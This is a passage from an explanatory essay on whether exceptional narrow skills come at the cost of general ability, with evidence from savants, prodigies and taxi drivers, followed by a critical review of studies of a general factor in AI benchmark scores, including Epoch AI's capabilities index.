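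A low IQ score may also overstate a general deficit. The autistic people in Meilleur and colleagues' study averaged 0.85 standard deviations below the population mean on the Wechsler intelligence scales, which rely partly on language, but 0.54 above it on a pattern-completion test. Someone who speaks little can therefore appear generally impaired on one test but not on another.

### Why skill beside disability stands out

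Savants can exist without a negative relationship between skill and general ability. Suppose a skill such as drawing correlates at 0.3 with IQ in the population, and we call anyone in the top 2.3 per cent for that skill outstanding. If skill and IQ follow the usual bell curve, the chance of being outstanding at a given IQ is as follows.

| IQ | Chance of an outstanding skill |
|---|---|
| 70 | 1 in 310 |
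| 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 130 | 1 in 14 |

Outstanding skill is more than 20 times as common at an IQ of 130 as at 70, but a large town would still contain several people with an IQ near 70 who draw superbly. They attract journalists and psychologists because the contrast is surprising, while people with an IQ of 130 who draw equally well are just called talented. Treffert's definition of savant syndrome requires a disability, injury or disease, so a collection of savants excludes people who have the skill without the deficit.

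Chance alone cannot explain why savant skills are so common in autism. Something about autism seems to favour these skills, and low general ability does not seem to be the reason. If low general ability released skill, savants would also be common among people whose intellectual disability has other causes, but they are rare. Among children in the general population, parents report special abilities more often when the child has a higher IQ, and also when the child has more autistic traits.

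Some measures of uneven ability create the pattern that a trade-off between narrow skill and general ability predicts. Meilleur and colleagues tested 43 autistic people and 38 others on telling apart tones of nearly the same pitch and on copying patterns with coloured blocks. They counted a "peak" when someone scored at least one standard deviation above their own IQ. By this measure, 57.5 per cent of the autistic participants had a peak on at least one test, against 13.2 per cent of the others, and autistic people with lower IQs had more peaks.

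Because the measure subtracts IQ, a lower IQ makes a peak more likely at any level of perceptual ability. The autistic group's average IQ was 0.39 standard deviations below the population mean, and the comparison group's was 0.48 above it. If the two groups had done equally well on a test that correlated at 0.3 with IQ, about 30 per cent of the autistic group and 10 per cent of the comparison group would still have had a peak. The actual figures were 38 and 6 per cent for the blocks and 47 and 9 per cent for pitch. The autistic group was 0.73 standard deviations better at telling pitches apart, so it did have a perceptual advantage, but a much smaller one than the percentages suggest.

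### Attention to detail, freed resources and practice

The psychologist Uta Frith proposed in 1989 that autistic people have weak central coherence, a tendency to take in details at the expense of the whole. This would be a trade-off in how a mind handles information. Someone who sees separate squares instead of one overall shape can more easily copy a pattern with blocks, and may find it easier to draw a building, but might miss the point of a story.

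Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital suggested that the trade-off is in how people divide their time and thought. Most people spend a good deal of both on what others are thinking, and an autistic person who is less interested in this could put them into music or calendar dates instead. The third common explanation is practice, which in one version comes from an obsessive urge to repeat and perfect a skill.

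Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, tested all three by comparing 44 autistic adults who reported a savant skill with 36 autistic adults who did not and 31 non-autistic adults. Both autistic groups described themselves as more focused on detail than the non-autistic group did, but the savants did not differ from the other autistic people. If savants had diverted resources from social life, they should have reported weaker social and communication skills than the other autistic people, but they did not. They scored higher than the other autistic people on sensory sensitivity, interest in rules and systems, and a scale measuring worries and the need to get things "just right".

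These were self-reports, and one of the studies that Hughes and colleagues cite did find that savants focused more on detail when the task was engaging. Still, the results fit an explanation based on practice better than one based on diverted social resources. Practice takes time, so somebody who draws for six hours a day has less time for other things, even if they have high general ability.

Hughes and colleagues then taught the calendar rules for 2015 to 13 autistic savants who could not already do calendar calculation, 10 autistic people without savant skills and 35 people without autism. After about 35 minutes of training, the savants averaged 14.7 correct answers out of 20, the other autistic people 11.6 and the people without autism 15.4. The differences were not statistically significant. On the harder questions the savants took about 18 seconds, compared with 12 for the other groups.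 Hughes and colleagues suggest that the savants were checking their answers more carefully, although they may just have found the questions harder. One year's dates are a small part of what a calendar savant knows, but the experiment shows that ordinary people can learn the basic rules without any obvious loss of other abilities.

Good working memory may help too. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) reports that autistic children with savant skills had highly superior working memory and did better on tests of analytic skills than those without savant skills. Working memory is related to general reasoning, so we would expect the opposite if savant skills required a general deficit.

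### Switching off part of the brain

The neuroscientist Allan Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, makes the boldest case for a trade-off between savant skills and conceptual thinking. He argues that everyone has savant skills but most people cannot use them. In his view, the brain receives detailed information about lines, quantities and sounds, then groups it into concepts such as "face" or "about a hundred", and most people are aware only of the concepts. Savants, he argues, have "privileged access" to the less processed information because the inhibition that normally blocks it has failed. Weakening concept formation should therefore bring out the skills.

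Snyder and colleagues tested this with repetitive magnetic stimulation, in which pulses from a coil held against the head temporarily reduce activity in the brain below it. They aimed the pulses at the left anterior temporal lobe, an area important for the meaning of words and objects. The studies Snyder describes were small.

| Task | Participants | Result after stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing an animal or a face from memory | 11 | 4 changed their style markedly |
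| Spotting a repeated word in a familiar proverb | The same 11 | 2 improved noticeably |
| Guessing the number of items on a screen | 12 | 10 improved, and 8 of these got worse again an hour later |
| Remembering which words were on a list | 14 | 36 per cent fewer false memories, with true memories intact |

In the guessing task, participants saw between 50 and 150 items for a second and a half, too briefly to count them. Eight people's accuracy rose and fell with the real stimulation, but none of the eight showed this pattern with a sham version. Snyder puts the odds of such a result by chance at about one in a thousand. This is the strongest of the four results. The drawings are weaker evidence because a new style is not necessarily better, and only two of the four people whose style changed also had the sham treatment.

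Robyn Young and colleagues came closest to an independent replication. In 2004 they reported that five of their 17 participants improved on savant-like tasks during stimulation. Snyder called the evidence preliminary and the hypothesis unproven, and asked independent researchers to repeat the work. Even a successful replication would be limited evidence about savant skills, because guessing the number of dots slightly more accurately falls far short of drawing a city from memory.

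The experiments could support a trade-off if the gain came with a loss. In other studies, people understood words, pictures and idioms less well after stimulation of the temporal lobe. Nobody has shown that the people whose guesses improved most also lost the most understanding. Such a link would be evidence of a trade-off between meaning and detail, but not between one skill and intelligence as a whole.

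### Skills that appear after brain damage

Skills have also appeared after larger losses from injury, surgery or disease. Treffert describes an eight-year-old boy who began to calculate calendar dates after surgeons removed the left half of his brain, and another who showed unusual mechanical skill after a bullet wound left him mute, deaf and partly paralysed. Bruce Miller and colleagues reported 12 people who developed artistic or musical skills during frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain. Scans showed poor function in the left anterior temporal lobe, the area that Snyder later targeted.

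Treffert proposes that damage to one brain area releases capacities in another that the first had been inhibiting. This is plausible, but the cases are rare. A worldwide registry of 319 savants includes only about 32 who acquired their skills after an injury or disease, while millions of people have strokes every year. If losing general function usually released a skill, neurologists would see it constantly. People who survive an illness may also take up painting because they have time or have lost their inhibitions about it, and nobody knows how well they would have painted before.

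Treffert reports cases in which people gained an exceptional skill without any loss of other abilities, including one after a lightning strike. Another eleven people have described suddenly gaining a skill without any disability or brain injury. These accounts are mostly self-reported, but if some are accurate, an exceptional skill can appear without a general deficit.

If exceptional narrow skills require general deficits, a savant's skill should decline when their general abilities improve. The best-known case is Nadia, an autistic girl who had almost no language but drew with astonishing realism from the age of about three. At school she had intensive help with language, learned to speak in short sentences and gradually stopped drawing realistically. For a while she used both a realistic and an infantile style, sometimes on the same sheet. Many people concluded that language had displaced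 her art.

Treffert considers her an exception. In his experience, training the special skill tends to improve a savant's language and social abilities without any loss of the skill. He points to Wiltshire, who has kept his ability, and to Lemke, who progressed from copying other people's music exactly to improvising and then composing. Meilleur and colleagues found that autistic people had lost between 5 and 22 per cent of their special skills, depending on the type. Children give up interests for many reasons, so these losses need not result from general improvement.

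### Child prodigies

Child prodigies reach an adult professional standard in a demanding field, such as music or mathematics, at a very young age. They are useful here because the definition of a prodigy does not require a disability. Joanne Ruthsatz and Jourdan Urbach tested eight of them in 2012. Their IQs ranged from 108 to 147, and all eight were in the top 1 per cent for working memory. Three had a diagnosis of autism.

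These eight prodigies are a very small group, selected for achievement, and families who encourage a child's talent may also raise children who do well on tests. But if an outstanding skill required a general deficit, all eight would have had one, and none did. In a later study of 18 prodigies, the young artists scored below the general population on average in the visual and spatial part of the test, although their working memory was excellent. Their abilities were uneven, but their skill at drawing did not come with a general deficit.

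### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

The trade-off might instead have happened during evolution. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) trained chimpanzees to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the right order. A young male, Ayumu, got about 80 per cent of trials right whether he saw the numerals for 650 milliseconds or 210. University students did about as well at 650 milliseconds but fell to about 40 per cent at 210.

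Matsuzawa later proposed that human ancestors lost this kind of immediate memory as they acquired language. But the comparison was unfair because Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns showed in 2009 that two people who practised the task could match him, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two trained students had outperformed him. Two people are enough to refute the claim that humans lack the ability. Even if chimpanzees had still done better, they differ from us in so many ways that we could not tell whether language had replaced this kind of memory in humans.

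### London's taxi drivers

London taxi drivers are better evidence that an exceptional narrow skill can weaken other abilities. To qualify, they have to learn the layout of about 25,000 streets, which usually takes three or four years. In 2006 Eleanor Maguire, Katherine Woollett and Hugo Spiers compared 18 of them with 17 bus drivers, who drive in the same traffic but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers had more grey matter in the posterior part of the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, and less in the anterior part. The longer they had been driving taxis, the larger the difference. They knew London better than the bus drivers, but after a delay they were worse at reproducing a complicated drawing they had copied.

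People with an unusual hippocampus might be more likely to become taxi drivers, so Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed trainees from the start. The 39 who qualified gained grey matter in the posterior hippocampus, while those who failed and a comparison group did not. The groups began with similar memory scores, but the newly qualified drivers ended up worse than the comparison group at recalling the complicated drawing. This is much better evidence than the first study provided, but the experiment was not randomised, and the trainees who qualified had also studied longer and may have differed in other ways.

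The taxi drivers' loss was in one kind of visual memory, and the bus drivers did not have higher general intelligence. An outstanding narrow skill can therefore weaken a related narrow skill, probably because both depend on the same part of the brain. No case here establishes that it must lower general ability. Prodigies have exceptional skills without a general deficit, and among autistic people such skills are more common at higher IQs. In most savants, the narrow skill seems to have survived, or grown through practice, alongside a general deficit that did not cause it.

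## How strongly scores on AI benchmarks correlate

People and other animals share much of their biology, and that alone might make their abilities correlate. Language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, lack this shared biology, so researchers have begun to look for a positive manifold among them too. Each model takes the place of a person, and each benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, takes the place of a test. Researchers calculate correlations, loadings and factors as before.

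The samples are less similar. Psychologists usually test unrelated people of about the same age, or adjust for age, as Spearman did with his schoolboys. Developers release AI models one after another, intending each to beat the last, and many models are copies of an older one with some extra training. A sample of models is therefore like a group of people that ranges from toddlers to adults and includes many near-twins.

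### The first two studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks, including summarising news articles, solving school mathematics problems and answering questions about a passage. The correlations between tasks were largely positive, averaging 0.56. The researchers extracted three factors rather than one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together, these accounted for 82 per cent of the variance, and they correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51.

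The evidence for exactly three abilities is weak. The three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want 0.95. The sample of 29 AI models was also very small for 27 tasks, and 21 of them came from three companies.

Ilić and Gignac used far more models. In March 2024 they took 3,862 from the Hugging Face website and removed near-copies by statistical clustering and by comparing names and sizes, which left 591. Looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave very similar results. All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. In humans, the average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

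Measurement error accounts for nearly half of that difference. Benchmark scores contain less error because a benchmark can have thousands of questions and a model does not get tired. Ilić and Gignac put the typical reliability of their tests at 0.97, compared with perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice for the parts of a human intelligence test. Correcting for this error with the earlier formula would raise the average correlation to about 0.58 to 0.65 for people and 0.75 for models.

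The choice of tests probably explains some of the rest. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and sections of the same exam ought to correlate strongly. The three that measured general and professional knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the tests measured spatial ability, which psychologists include in any broad set of human tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so similar content cannot be the whole explanation either.

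### Larger and newer samples

More recent studies have found an even stronger common factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70 per cent of the variance, although two further factors were larger than chance would produce.

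Haznitrama and colleagues took their result as a sign that the usual benchmarks are redundant, and they adapted three tests from neuropsychology to look for something different. Across ten models, the average score on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with performance on standard benchmarks. But a test of completing patterns in pictures had a correlation of only 0.09 with performance on those benchmarks. With only ten models, the true correlation for that test could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, a set of benchmarks with more picture puzzles might have a weaker general factor.

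The largest sample comes from the Hugging Face leaderboard on which MATH and MuSR correlate positively across all models but negatively among 188 well-known ones. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined over 4,000 open models' answers to individual questions from its six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one in which every answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the question's benchmark. The general factor was closely tied to model size. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 1.05 units higher on it, after adjusting for who submitted the model and how they trained it. The corresponding difference was 0.52 for the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and no more than 0.13 for any of the other five.

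Even so, a leaderboard average is a poor guide to this general factor among the best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor, only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent remained in the top 1 per cent.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. (Its page gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15.) Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, although one paragraph of the page swaps these two figures. Because the benchmarks agree this much, Epoch publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model estimated from its results on many benchmarks.

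The most recent analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), uses a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard whose operator tests every model in the same way. Of the study's 421 model configurations, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at one setting of how much it reasons before answering, so one model can appear several times.) Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively.

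| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Average correlation | Share of variance on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, for comparison | – | – | 0.45 to 0.50 | 40 to 50% (factor) |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors instead of one |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% (factor) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Not given | 75% (factor) |
| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair | 15 or 17 | 0.73 (median, ranks) | Not given |
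| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 (ranks) | 79% (component) |

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they named after skills such as understanding long documents and following instructions. Their results are compatible with one strong common dimension, although they seem to contradict the other studies. The number of factors depends heavily on the method. They kept components that explained more variance than a single test, and also required the factors to together explain 85 per cent of the variance. If 60 models had completely unrelated scores on 44 tasks, about 18 components would pass the first threshold by chance. Maimon and colleagues also assumed that the skills were uncorrelated, which spreads a general factor over all eight. Their results do show that models with nearly equal overall ratings can have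 quite different strengths.

### What pushes the figures up

Release date has the largest effect that researchers have measured. Newer models are better at almost everything, much as older children are. Suppose that two benchmarks measure unrelated skills but both improve over time, and that release date explains a share R² of the variance in each. Their correlation across models will be

r = √(R²<sub>A</sub> × R²<sub>B</sub>)

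If release date explains half of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks, the scores will correlate at 0.5 even if they have nothing else in common. This follows from Spearman's equation, with release date in place of g. Any collection of models from different years will therefore seem to have a general factor, even if the abilities are otherwise independent.

Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks in its data. One measures how long a task a model can complete, and covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Those models differ so much in ability that almost any other test would rank them in the same order. The other measures how well models understand fiction, and covers only models released since December 2024. Over such a short period, two benchmarks can easily rank models differently.

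Shared training data can also make benchmark scores correlate. The text of the internet contains history, code and mathematics together, so a model that learns more of it is likely to improve at all three. Data that every model had learned equally well would not have this effect, because correlations depend on differences between models. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at and can prepare a model for several at once.

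Another problem is that many of the 4,000 entries on the leaderboard are versions of a small number of base models, as Hardy and colleagues note. The sample can therefore be much less informative than its size suggests. If a hundred entries descended from one good model and a hundred from one poor model, every pair of benchmarks would correlate strongly, but the evidence would amount to little more than a comparison of two models.

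At the other extreme, some correlations are based on only a few models, because Epoch AI requires just five with scores on both benchmarks in a pair. A correlation of 0.73 among five models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98. The median over many pairs is less uncertain, but companies choose which benchmark scores to publish, so the models with both scores are not a random sample.

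Saturated benchmarks can raise or lower the correlation. On a four-choice test, a weak model that guesses gets about 25 per cent, and a strong one may get close to 100. If most models are near one end or the other, their scores form two clumps, and a model will be in the same clump on any two such tests, which raises the correlation. The scores on the two history tests that Ilić and Gignac used have roughly this shape, and the tests correlated at 0.97. If a study includes only recent models, most of which score close to the maximum, a ceiling effect lowers the correlation instead, as it does when able people take an easy test.

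### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to separate the effect of time from the common dimension. He collected published scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with results on all five of these:

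- MMLU tests academic and professional knowledge.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words.
- MATH consists of competition problems.
- HumanEval asks for short computer programs.
- GPQA Diamond asks science questions at graduate level.

The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, and the five benchmarks had almost equal weights.

He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Release date explained between 47 per cent (GSM8K) and 72 per cent (GPQA Diamond) of the variance. The residuals, or how far each model scored above or below the line for its date, still correlated positively in all ten pairs of benchmarks, with an average of 0.71. Their first component accounted for 77 per cent of the variance.

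Krakauer compares the 0.71 with 0.82, but the 0.82 is an average over a different set of eight benchmarks. By the earlier formula for the first component, a share of 90 per cent on five equally weighted benchmarks implies an average correlation of nearly 0.88, so removing the time trend lowered the average correlation by about 0.17, not 0.11. Fitting a straight line may also remove too little of the trend. If progress sped up, the line would be too high in some periods and too low in others for every benchmark at once, and part of the trend would remain in the 77 per cent.

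The rise and fall in the title comes from analysing four eras of models separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

| Era | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 every developer relied on larger models and more data, so all abilities improved together. Developers then began to specialise, some of them in models that reason at length before answering, and the common dimension weakened.

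The fall from 92 to 64 per cent depends on the last era, which has only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still account for about 60 per cent of the variance on average, because so few points nearly always lie close to some line. The 64 per cent result is therefore close to what we would expect with no common dimension, but it cannot rule out a strong one. Krakauer accepts that this era has too few models for a statistical test.

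He puts more weight on the fall between the second and third eras, from 92 to 77 per cent with all five benchmarks. Each figure is based on only seven models. For a single pair of benchmarks, a change in correlation from 0.90 to 0.71 between two groups of seven could easily arise by chance, and averaging over ten pairs helps only a little because all ten use the same seven models. The third era was also half as long as the second, so its models probably differed less in overall ability, and their average score had risen from 59 to 80 per cent, leaving less room below the maximum. Both would weaken the correlations even if the models had not become more specialised.

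Krakauer also reports that the component changed direction by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, entered the sample, and he suggests that this changed what general intelligence meant. But the weights before and after were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.99, and removing single models from the full sample moved the component by up to 5.6 degrees.

### Signs of specialisation

To look for trade-offs, Krakauer removed the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten residual correlations were negative, and their average was −0.24. He concludes that, beneath the general factor, knowledge trades off against code, and simple arithmetic trades off against competition mathematics. However, removing the first component from any five tests with similar weights on it leaves an average correlation of about −0.25, so the average is not evidence of trade-offs in these models.

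The differences between pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond had a residual correlation of +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of +0.53, which suggests a cluster of hard reasoning and a cluster of routine procedures. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond had the most negative residual correlation, at −0.80. But these residuals describe only the tenth of the variance that the first component did not explain. When Krakauer removed the time trend instead, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.47. Models that were good at school mathematics for their time also tended to be good at graduate science, though the link with programming was stronger.

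Training methods provide better evidence of specialisation. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, instruction tuning, which is extra training in answering requests, correlated at +0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with language modelling. A model that has learned to reply to people might well become worse at predicting ordinary text. Similarly, Hardy and colleagues found that models with a chat template, the fixed conversation format that usually goes with instruction tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following, and 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. The gain was very consistent across their analyses, but the loss was much less so. These are still comparisons between different models, whose developers may have made other choices that affected both scores.

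### Models of the same date or size

Zhu applied the same kind of date adjustment to newer and more varied benchmarks. Because every standard criterion indicated a single factor, he extracted three to see how much of the variance they explained would fall on the first. The first factor's share was 74.5 per cent before the adjustment and 59.6 per cent after it. Three equally important factors would have had a third each, so one factor still dominated. Zhu had decided in advance that a drop of at least 15 percentage points would confirm that date mattered. The actual drop was 14.9 points, a near miss that he reported as a failure of the test.

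He also asked whether the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers with software tools, measure something the other eight don't. They did not form a separate factor. But when he hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than one, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The advantage disappeared with some prediction methods. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks slightly better, so a single score leaves out a little information about models in general, not just about their economic usefulness.

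Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead of date, using scores on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems. He argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation among Kearns's scores from 0.64 to 0.48.

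Whether the lower figure after controlling for size counts against a general ability depends on the question. If larger models are better at everything because they are larger, size is a common cause of the kind Spearman was looking for, and controlling for it removes part of what the general factor stands for. For somebody choosing between two models of the same size, the lower figure is the right one. Size also accounts for only part of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the two correlated at 0.54, or 0.62 by rank, so size explained between 29 and 38 per cent of the differences in the factor. Release date may matter more among the newest models, whose developers mostly do not publish their size. Zhu found that the computing power used in training explained little more after he controlled for date.

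After adjusting for date or size, the correlations between benchmarks are still at least as large as those between human cognitive tests, but they allow many more exceptions than the raw correlations do. If scores follow the bell curve, a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second about 84 per cent of the time at Krakauer's raw average correlation of nearly 0.88. This falls to 75 per cent for models of the same date, where the correlation is 0.71. At the 0.48 that Kearns found after adjusting for size, it is 66 per cent, about the same as for two people taking two cognitive tests.

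## Whether AI models gain generally or skill by skill

Scores on different AI benchmarks correlate strongly. This may be because developers are raising one ability that every task draws on, or because they are raising dozens of separate skills at the same time. Epoch AI's post *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the first possibility "deep" and the second "contingent".

### Two explanations for the same scores

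In the deep case, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are unrelated and a developer has to work on each separately. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of the abilities and the scores rise together.

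The deep explanation applies the common-cause account to machines, so that one general ability raises all of a model's scores. The contingent explanation is that a developer with a larger budget can improve many skills separately, much as a richer family can buy both a bigger house and a bigger car. Suppose a developer's models score 40 on each of three skills, including mathematics, in one year and 50 in the next, and in the third year the developer works only on mathematics. The deep explanation predicts that the other two scores will also rise, while the contingent one predicts that they will stay near 50.

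| | Mathematics | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, either explanation | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Year 2, either explanation | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Year 3, deep | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Year 3, contingent | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Only the third year distinguishes general gains from skill-by-skill gains. Developers rarely have a year like that, because a company that sells a general assistant can't let its model stop improving at programming while competitors' models keep improving.

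The truth could also lie in between. Let τ be the gain in each other skill when a developer improves one skill by one unit. If the developer does e units of work on each of k skills, every skill rises by e(1 + (k − 1)τ). Raising all the skills by one unit therefore takes a total amount of work of

k / (1 + (k − 1)τ)

| Transfer τ | Work needed to raise 20 skills by one unit |
|---|---|
| 0 (contingent) | 20 |
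| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 (deep) | 1 |

Every row would have the same benchmark scores but a different cost. A transfer of only a tenth would cut the cost by about two thirds. Epoch AI notes that if the contingent explanation is right, developers must pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, so progress will keep looking general only while growth and investment last.

Some AI models gain a single skill, and others gain many together. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Language models learned to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text and overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Their broad gains are weaker evidence of a single ability than they seem, because the web contains text relevant to most of those tasks.

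### How Epoch AI puts every model on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach behind the ECI, Epoch AI's single score for each model. It resembles a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)</sup>)

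Here C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability (its ECI), and D<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>b</sub> are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model should score 50 per cent when its capability equals the difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Going from an ECI of 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

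Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without release dates or computing power. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the numbers only have meaning relative to those two models.

The formula gives each model a single capability, so it assumes a common dimension rather than testing for one. Suppose that a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark both have a difficulty of 145 and the same slope and noise. A model that scores 75 per cent on mathematics and 25 per cent on programming will get an ECI of 145, the same as a model that scores 50 per cent on both, because the formula treats the first model's uneven profile as noise.

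The choice of benchmarks also favours a single dimension. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. On the contingent explanation, economically valuable skills are the ones developers pay for. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get low scores, and a system that does only one thing, like AlphaGo, would have too few scores to qualify. These choices suit an index of general usefulness, but they leave out cases that would show strength in one ability without strength in others.

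Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as we would expect of a model with a general score of 160. These indices can reveal a sudden jump in one domain, or one company's models moving from behind to ahead. They can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than programming over the long term, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. Unequal long-term progress would be one sign that developers improve each skill separately.

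### What remains after the general dimension

Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis, which does not assume a single dimension. It used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The twelve largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, the graduate science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

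Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. These are the largest weights on the second component.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | +0.37 |
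| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so the post calls it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model completes long programming tasks by itself. If this work had raised a single underlying ability, Anthropic's models should also have become exceptional at advanced mathematics, but they did not. Epoch AI counts this as a little evidence for the contingent explanation.

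This is weak evidence, because the five Claude models are closely related and amount to little more than one observation. The negative weights come from the method, like the negative residual correlations among Spearman's schoolboys, so they are not evidence of a trade-off. When all the weights on the first component are positive, some on the second must be negative. The −0.26 for FrontierMath means that the Claude models did worse at hard mathematics than their general level would predict, not that training on computer use made their mathematics worse.

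### An index with four axes

A single scale works less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four abilities per test-taker and included human groups ranging from average people to committees of experts. A test-taker's expected score on a benchmark depends on a weighted sum of the four abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

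The researchers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. By late August 2026, models had passed every human group on the scientific axis, partly because broad recall helps on those tests. Human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence, the axis defined by abstract puzzles. The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than the single scale did.

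The improvement is evidence against a literal single ability, but the four axes are less certain than their names suggest. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. To get consistent axes, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people on every skill, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. The second assumption builds in some of the general progress that the two explanations are meant to explain. The legacy axis consists mainly of old benchmarks that nobody has run on the newest models.

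### Rankings without distances

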